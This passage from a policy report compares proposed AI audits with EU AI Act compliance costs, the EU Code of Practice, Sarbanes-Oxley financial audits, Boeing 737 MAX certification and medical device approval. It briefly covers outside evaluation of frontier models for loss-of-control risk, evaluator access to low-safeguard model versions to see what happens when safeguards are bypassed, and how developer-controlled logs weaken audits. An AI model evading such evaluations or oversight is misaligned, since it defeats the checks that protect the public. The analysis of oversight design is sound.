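The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. These costs are far below the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the lowest price of a frontier audit, but they are for a much smaller system, and the company often does the checking itself.

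The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, estimated a much higher cost of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system. It also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Most of the €400,000 was for building a quality management system from nothing, which a study for the Commission had priced at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

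Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on that study, replied that the larger totals misused its figures. Many companies already have a quality management system or do some of what the Act requires, and most AI is not high-risk. A company also needs only one quality management system for all its products. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much companies already have in place. A medical software company with 20 products may add little to its existing procedures, while a start-up with one product could incur most of the higher estimated cost. Both estimates predate the final law and the standards, so neither reflects what the standards will require.

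### Outside evaluators for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but they may do the testing themselves.

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how to comply until harmonised standards are available. It goes further than the Act by asking developers to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model as well. The risks to be tested include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

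The Code does not require an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception prevents the shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but a developer might also find nobody suitable because it offered poor terms.

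After release, developers are also to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with few safeguards. The second version lets them find out what the model can do if someone gets past the safeguards.

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Code calls for an evaluation rather than a full audit, so the developer still decides, for example, how much help with a cyberattack is too much for a model to give.

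## Financial audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Detailed rules specify how a company listed on a US stock exchange must count its sales, debts and profits, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets AI developers decide how much risk is acceptable. An outside auditor checks every year that the company has followed these rules. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which added an audit of companies' internal controls and created a regulator to inspect the auditors. Researchers now know fairly well what the extra audit costs, but they still disagree about how much it improves the accounts.

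### How a financial audit works

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the US accounting rules that auditors use as criteria. Suppose a company sells a three-year subscription to an online service for $300,000 on 1 December. It provides one month of service before the year ends, so it may count only about $8,300 as that year's revenue. If it counts the whole $300,000, any competent auditor can identify the error and calculate its size.

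The auditing standards for listed companies come from a different body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator created in 2002.

An auditor looks for material errors rather than every error. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it significant. Auditors often start with a threshold of 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, which is $5 million for a company that earns $100 million before tax. They use a lower figure, perhaps $3.5 million, when testing individual accounts, because several small errors can add up to a material one. Even a $1 million error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

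Suppose customers owe the company $500 million, and the auditor wants to know whether $5 million or more of that is fictitious. The auditor treats the total as 500 million separate dollars, picks 300 at random and checks the invoice each one belongs to, often by writing to the customer. If $5 million, or 1 per cent, were fictitious, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that all 300 dollars were genuine. This method also favours large invoices, since a $1 million invoice is 1,000 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one.

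A satisfied auditor gives an unqualified opinion, stating with reasonable assurance that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The auditor gives a qualified opinion if the accounts are fair with an exception, and an adverse opinion if they are misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, generally accepts only unqualified opinions on listed companies' accounts. A company therefore usually has to correct a material error before it can file, whereas an AI developer in Illinois can release a model despite an unfavorable audit.

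### Meeting a 60-day deadline

The SEC sets filing deadlines according to a company's revenue and its public float, which is the value of the shares held by outside investors.

| Public float | Annual report | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million or more | 60 days after year-end | 40 days after quarter-end |
| $75 million to $700 million, with revenue of at least $100 million | 75 days | 40 days |
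| Most other companies | 90 days | 45 days |

A large company whose financial year ends on 31 December must file by about 1 March, so its audit lag is at most 60 days. That is shorter than the lag for most of METR's work on Anthropic, even though the company may operate in dozens of countries.

Auditors meet this deadline by doing much of the work before the year ends. They plan in the spring, and in the summer and autumn they test the company's controls and check transactions from the first nine months. They also review each quarter's accounts, which gives investors something close to limited assurance. At the end of December they watch staff count the stock. In January and February they confirm bank balances, check the last few weeks' transactions and examine difficult estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

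Good controls reduce this final round of work. If the auditor has already found that the company's system reliably rejects fictitious invoices, a sample of 100 dollars might be enough instead of 300. Even if all 100 proved genuine, the sample alone would give only 63 per cent confidence, but the auditor can combine it with the evidence about the system.

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron's collapse showed that a company could exploit a precise accounting rule. The rules let a company keep a related entity's debts off its own balance sheet if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied at least 3 per cent of the entity's capital. Enron built a network of such entities to hide debts and losses, and some of them did not meet even the 3 per cent test. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts.

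Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $27 million was for consulting and other services besides the audit. The total was about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so it would have been within a rule limiting any client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's income. But Enron was an extremely important client for the partners and the Houston office that served it, so the pressure fell on them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, but the audited company still pays for the audit.

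Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts could not be found. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Auditing standards already covered how to confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank and having the reply sent directly to the auditor. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had instead relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

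If the documents were false, checking more of them would not have helped EY, Wirecard's auditor. EY needed evidence from a source that Wirecard did not control. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's own test logs has the same weakness, because the developer controls the logs.

### The audit of internal controls

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of every listed company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. One such control might be a rule that nobody can record a sale until a second employee has checked the contract. Section 404(b) requires the auditor of a larger company to test these controls and give a separate opinion on them.

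In 2003 the SEC estimated that managers' part of the work would take an average of 383 hours and cost about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fees. It had produced this figure after companies complained about an earlier estimate. In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year, including about $1.3 million on auditors. The remaining $3.1 million was 34 times the SEC's estimate, although the surveyed companies were much larger than average, with revenue of about $5 billion each.

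Critics put much of the blame on the PCAOB's first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), adopted in 2004. They complained that auditors used it as a checklist, testing minor controls in detail and repeating work that managers had already done. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced it with AS 5, which directs auditors to start with the accounts most likely to contain a material error and then test the controls that protect them.

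Suppose a retailer has 400 shops, each with $200 in petty cash. Even if all of it went missing, the loss would be $80,000, far below the $5 million threshold in the earlier example. Under AS 5, the auditor can largely ignore petty cash and spend the time on the system that records $2 billion of sales.

An SEC survey found that the average total compliance cost for companies subject to both parts of section 404 fell from about $2.9 million before the 2007 reforms to $2.3 million after them. AS 5 probably caused only part of this decline, because costs also fell as companies gained experience.

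Since then, some costs appear to have risen without any change in the standard. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes one company whose auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, according to a member of its audit committee. Its audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, which the member blamed on PCAOB demands for more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that their approach had stayed the same. Annual surveys by the consulting firm Protiviti found that companies' internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, so this company may not be typical.

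### Exemptions for smaller companies

The fixed costs of these audits burden small companies most. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley takes toll on smaller firms* describes an earlier GAO report, which found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue. Companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million from section 404(b). SEC staff then studied companies with floats of $75 million to $250 million and found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting them would justify the loss of investor protection (Claims Journal, 2011). Congress and the SEC widened the exemptions anyway. Since 2012, most newly listed companies with revenue below about $1 billion have been exempt for up to five years, and since 2020 so have many companies with revenue below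 $100 million.

In a GAO sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption, median audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. They had risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all listed companies. Other estimates range from about $100,000 a year in audit fees to $759,000 in the first year with staff and consultants included. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative Ann Wagner put the cost to small companies at more than $1 million a year in some cases, according to *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* (Ho, 2025).

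In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt far more companies from the controls audit. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (SEC, 2026) would require the audit only for companies that have a public float of at least $2 billion and have filed reports for at least five years. About 1,600 companies would no longer need one, roughly 60 per cent of those that do now. The SEC estimates that the whole package, which also reduces what companies must disclose, would save them $1.9 billion a year. It has separately proposed to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, which would give auditors fewer chances to notice a problem early.

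US accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). That is about $250,000 for each newly exempt company, close to GAO's figure. The potential loss gives the firms a strong interest in defending the requirement.

The SEC argues that companies eligible for the lighter rules account for only about 6 per cent of the market's total public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that this treats investors as if they owned a share of the whole market. The five-year condition would also exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova, for example, has a public float of $144 billion and already gets a controls audit, but it became a separate company only in 2024.

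### Does the controls audit improve the accounts?

The 2011 SEC staff study found that auditors' tests of controls generally led companies to disclose weaknesses that their managers had not previously disclosed. Investors seem to value these audits. In a 2009 study cited by the SEC, companies that had reported weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor saw their cost of raising money from shareholders fall by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of that opinion. But some of these companies may have improved in other ways at the same time.

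Auditors also miss many problems. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that had published unreliable accounts and later corrected them. Only 34 per cent of them had received a warning from their auditor about weak controls during the affected period or the year before. For the rest, the auditor had approved the controls and revised that opinion only after the problem became public.

Comparisons of exempt and audited companies give mixed results. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 per cent of the smaller exempt companies had to make material corrections to a year's accounts, compared with 2.7 per cent of medium-sized companies that had a controls audit. Among exempt companies that had recently joined the stock market, the rate was 4 per cent. Young companies may make more mistakes whether or not anyone audits their controls, so these figures cannot isolate the audit's effect.

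The SEC's 2020 exemption allowed a better test. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies that had just become exempt with similar companies that had not, and found no significant difference in the quality of their controls or accounts. The SEC cites this working paper to support its proposal but concedes that any harm might be gradual, because newly exempt companies have had recent audits of their controls.

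Evidence from share prices is also inconclusive. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* describes two studies of the law's effects on share returns that reached opposite conclusions. A 2007 study of the SEC's postponement of the section 404 requirements found that, among very small companies, those given a longer delay gained 1.3 per cent in value relative to those given a shorter one. This was about $286,000 for the median company in that group, which was worth $22 million. The study found no significant effect for larger companies, which suggests that the requirements' costs exceeded their benefits mainly for the smallest.

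In 2024 fewer than 6 per cent of exempt companies chose to have a controls audit. Most managers evidently thought it was not worth the price. But a company pays the full cost of its audit, while some of the benefit, such as greater public confidence in the stock market, goes to others.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects audit firms' work and publishes the results. It visits firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds it, so the firms it inspects cannot threaten its income.

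Inspectors record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows how often they found one in the audits they inspected at the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The 2020 and 2021 figures are from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the rest are from *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

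| Inspection year | Audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they reviewed at eight mid-sized audit firms in 2024, compared with 39 per cent across all firms. In 2025, inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they reviewed, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

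These rates do not measure how many companies published false accounts, because accounts can be correct even if the auditor did too little to check them (PCAOB, 2026). The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risky areas, so the results may not represent a firm's work as a whole. Still, auditors often lacked enough evidence despite detailed standards, long experience and annual inspections.

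The drop to 8 per cent is hard to interpret. At EY the rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 per cent in a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation caused the four firms' combined improvement, and notes that the PCAOB published no study explaining it, although it had published one the year before. The firms may have improved, but the PCAOB's board or the SEC may also have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The article says this is speculation because the process is confidential. In other countries the trend went the other way. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more listed-company audits with problems in 2025 than in 2024.

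Meanwhile, the PCAOB came under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In June 2026 the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month, the board proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced it would close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

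Enforcement continues, and in November the PCAOB created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). But inspection results now reach the public more slowly. The PCAOB published the large firms' 2024 results in March 2025 and their 2025 results only in August 2026. By then, many of the audit opinions covered were about 18 months old.

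### What AI auditors could borrow

In finance, bodies other than the audited company write the criteria, write the auditing standards and inspect the auditors. In AI, the developer often writes the criteria in its own safety framework, and nobody regularly checks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to do these jobs for AI.

Even a small inspection programme could help. Since 54 per cent of New York's published bias audits contained an impossible ratio, an inspector who reopened five at random would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the inspector would also need protection from political pressure, since a government can weaken an inspector without changing any auditing standards.

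AI auditors could also start with broad tests and drop those that prove unnecessary, as financial auditors did in the move from AS 2 to AS 5. They would have to be more careful than accountants, because a hacking test that this year's model fails completely may be the most important test of its successor, whereas petty cash will probably be as unimportant next year as it is now.

Materiality is harder to transfer, because AI failures have no common unit of measurement. An accountant can add a $2 million error in sales to a $1 million error in inventory and compare the total with a threshold. If a chatbot fails to report two gas leaks and reveals one customer's address, an auditor has no obvious way to add the failures together. The auditor therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of harm.

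Unlike many AI systems, accounts also do not change while the auditor examines them. A company's 2025 sales are fixed after 31 December 2025, so an opinion published in March 2026 still describes the same sales. The controls audit is a closer parallel to an AI audit because it concerns a company's procedures. Financial auditors often test a control in the summer, then check more briefly at year-end that it still works. An AI auditor could likewise examine a developer's release procedure, then check only whether the latest models had gone through it.

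## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aviation regulator must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, whereas accountants check a company's figures after the year has ended. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), spends years on each design and applies some of the most detailed safety rules in any industry. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

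### How a design gets its certificate

An approved design receives a type certificate. The rules for airliners cover everything from wing strength to switch labels. One requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

The FAA and the manufacturer settle which rules apply to a new aircraft design. The FAA's *How it Works* explains that the manufacturer then proposes methods of showing compliance, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. If the design has a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it or accept an equally safe alternative. The manufacturer must prove that it has met every requirement and sign a statement saying so. An aircraft manufacturer needs the regulator to agree to its benchmarks, whereas online platforms in Europe choose many of the benchmarks for their own audits.

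According to the FAA, a new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify, and a changed version of an existing type usually takes three to five. The cost of certification is harder to establish because manufacturers include it in development costs, which run to billions of dollars for an airliner. Taxes, including those on airline tickets, fund the FAA's own work, while the manufacturer pays for the tests, the documents and most of the people who check them.

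### More checks for more dangerous software

Aircraft software has its own standard, DO-178C. Engineers first work out what would happen if a system failed, and the worst outcome determines the software's level. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, lists how many objectives a developer must meet at each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated failures per flight hour | Objectives | Checked with independence |
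|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | More than 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Level A has almost three times as many objectives as Level D, and more than six times as many that need an independent check. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines an independent check as one done by someone who did not produce the item, so even a colleague on the same team would qualify.

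Testers could not confirm the Level A failure rate through flight testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one failure per billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

DO-178C relies on evidence of how carefully engineers built the software. At Levels A to C, they must trace the code back to written requirements and measure how much of it their tests exercise. At Level A, for example, if a program acts only when the flaps are up and the nose is too high, testers must change each condition separately and confirm that it can alter the result. At Level D, they can largely ignore the code and test whether the software meets its main requirements.

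The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) directs developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the same standard, and its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA's guidance as closely as practicable. A developer can therefore use much the same evidence with both agencies.

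### Manufacturers' employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check all this evidence. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Instead, it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

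These employees know the aircraft, can walk over to the engineer who designed a part and can start work long before the design is finished. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have access similar to an employee's, but Boeing employs and pays its representatives, and the managers waiting for their approval may also influence their careers.

### A new aircraft with an old certificate

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to the Airbus A320neo, which used less fuel than the existing 737. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. That November, Lion Air of Indonesia signed a $22 billion order that included 201 MAX aircraft. Boeing applied for certification in January 2012, so it had promised the aircraft to customers before the FAA began to examine it.

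The MAX was the 12th variant of the 737, which was first certified in 1967. Under the federal rule, a manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if a change is so extensive that the FAA must investigate nearly the whole aircraft again (rule reproduced on the website CustomsMobile). The FAA decided that the changes in the MAX were not that extensive and amended the existing certificate.

The FAA has since called the changes to the previous 737 "major" on one of its web pages and "minor" in *Airworthiness Certification*. Both sources give the changes as the reason Boeing received an amended certificate. An AI auditor deciding whether a new model is a material change would face a similar problem, without the decades of practice that aviation regulators have.

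A manufacturer seeking an amended certificate must still meet some modern rules, but it can get exceptions where compliance would be impractical. Boeing received one for the system that alerts pilots to faults, after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary, so anything that made the MAX seem different to pilots could cost Boeing money.

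### What changed in MCAS

The larger engines sat further forward and made the nose tend to rise in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

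Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds. The most the software could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and it could activate repeatedly. The same month, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how Boeing limited what the FAA examined. In 2013, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with a plan to present MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more attention from the FAA.

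This classification depended on the assumption in federal guidelines that a pilot would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to report this test to the FAA and did not do so. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited MCAS from relying on one sensor.

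In 2016, another of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, the two faults that later contributed most to the crashes. The representative told colleagues but not the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and its engineers and test pilots tried it in flight. Some of the agency staff who flew the aircraft knew about the 2016 redesign, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury later acquitted the only pilot to stand trial.

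### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The crew landed safely, but the captain did not mention the cut-off switches in the maintenance log. The next day, another crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off in similar circumstances, killing 157.

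The cause was the design of MCAS, not a coding error. It received a reading that the nose was too high and responded as its designers had specified. Tracing every line of code to a requirement would not have helped, because the requirement itself was dangerous.

The committee found another failure that such tracing should have made easier to catch. The FAA had certified the MAX with an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered the fault and kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or the pilots.

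### What the inquiries found

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China, the EU and Canada. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion.

The House committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating and received about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They also found that FAA managers had, at Boeing's request, overruled their own experts on several safety questions. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much.

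The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, concluded in a 2021 review that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. However, it found that the FAA's guidance was poorly suited to new technology in old aircraft, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The OIG also found that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

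These findings are compatible, and together they are more worrying than a broken rule would have been. The House committee argued that if an aircraft model could comply with the regulations and still crash twice in five months, the regulations needed fixing. An auditor who checked only whether the FAA followed its procedures could have found nothing wrong.

A separate inquiry by the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican control, found that the FAA and Boeing still had a close relationship after the crashes. It found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which the agency was running to decide whether the MAX could return to service.

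### The 2020 reform and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to do delegated work, and managers who interfere with these employees risk fines. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating decisions on new or unusual features. FAA policy now lets the employees who do delegated work speak freely to agency officials at any time.

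The law also addresses what the FAA was not told about MCAS. Section 105(c), reprinted by CustomsMobile, orders the FAA to require anyone changing an airliner's design to list all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start. This requirement would have made it harder to present MCAS as part of an older system. A list made at the start would not have included the 2016 redesign, but other parts of the law require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and keep it up to date.

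Evidence on whether the reform worked is mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against representatives. As of June 2026, two of the watchdog's 14 recommendations were still open. One was to update the changed-product rule, which had allowed the MAX to use an amended certificate. The other was to improve the procedures of the FAA group that works on pilot training.

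Approval has certainly become slower. The table compares the time from first flight to certification for the four main versions of the MAX.

| Version | First flight | Certification | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 1 year, 1 month |
| MAX 9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 months |
| MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8 years, 5 months |
| MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5 years, 4 months |

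Stricter oversight caused only part of the delay. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reports that the FAA made Boeing update the flight-control software, improve cockpit alerts and redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. Boeing also blamed the pandemic and the change to new certification procedures. If the anti-ice system could have damaged an engine in flight, some of those years of delay made the aircraft safer.

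The delays also made the MAX 7 and MAX 10 miss a legal deadline. After December 2022, the 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts. Congress lifted the deadline for the two models on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX family. The MAX 10's approval brought these requirements into force (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

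An aircraft with a safe design can still be unsafe if it is built badly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. FAA inspectors will stay in Boeing's factories, but the agency also wants to speed up certification. According to Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process*, the FAA plans to rewrite its standards so that fewer designs need exemptions and special conditions. This could save time without lowering standards if the new rules cover technology that the agency now handles case by case. The FAA had not specified which conditions it would drop.

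### Why trained neural networks do not fit

DO-178C assumes that people write requirements and then write code to meet them. A neural network instead learns from examples and stores what it learns in thousands or billions of numbers. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explains why the usual evidence loses its value.

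Suppose a neural network looks at camera images and reports whether a runway is clear. No engineer can point to the number inside it that corresponds to "detect a parked fuel truck", so nobody can trace that requirement to the code. Measuring code coverage, the share of the code that tests run, doesn't help either. In ordinary software, it reveals untested sections that may contain errors. But every image passes through the entire network, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

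The problem is smallest at Level D, where DO-178C has few requirements for the code. Collins chose that level for a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the advice. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses to settle questions that its rules don't cover. The network had to meet the same safety requirements as conventional software.

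Bezzecchi and colleagues call the American approach "applications first" and the European one "standards first". The FAA learns from individual projects and expects general standards to follow, much as Ajeya Cotra wants evidence about AI risk to come before audit standards. EASA began with general guidance. A company that sells in both markets may have to satisfy each regulator separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make machine learning too expensive to use.

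### Machine-learning standards in 2026

Industry groups are trying to write one standard for the United States and Europe. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains why existing standards could not be used reliably for AI. The standard that follows it, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will cover how developers select data, train a model, test it and confirm that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did in training.

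The joint committee dates from 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee's European half, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Guidance on applying it to particular uses should follow in mid-2027.

Even then, the first edition will cover only Levels C and D. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on how to approve a neural network whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The FAA also worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how to evaluate the finished one. It wants developers, for example, to measure how large the model's errors are likely to be and how much a small change in the input alters the output, and to check whether the data cover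 all the conditions in which the model will operate.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. They cover AI reliability, human factors and ethics, but only for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

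In June 2026 EASA released a draft that extends its technical guidance to systems able to operate with little or no human intervention, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until August. Earlier guidance had concentrated on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and then stay fixed. That guidance also required developers to reassess the evidence whenever they changed the computer that runs the model. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised them to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in an emergency.

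## Medical device approval for software that changes

Medical regulators have more experience with machine learning than aviation regulators do. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use it, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices. Device makers have run into two problems that AI auditors are likely to share. In Europe, stricter rules created more work than the certifiers could handle. In the United States, a company that improves its software may need a new authorisation for the improvement.

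### More requirements than certifiers

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that a company had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal helped persuade the EU to adopt the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in 2017. The MDR, which has applied since May 2021, requires more clinical evidence than the old rules and puts much more software into the risk classes that need an outside check.

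Notified bodies carry out these checks, as they do for some biometric systems under the AI Act. A notified body examines the maker's quality management system and, for riskier devices, the evidence for the product itself. The maker cannot sell the device in the EU without the notified body's certificate. The notified bodies also had to qualify again under the MDR, and few had done so when applications began to arrive.

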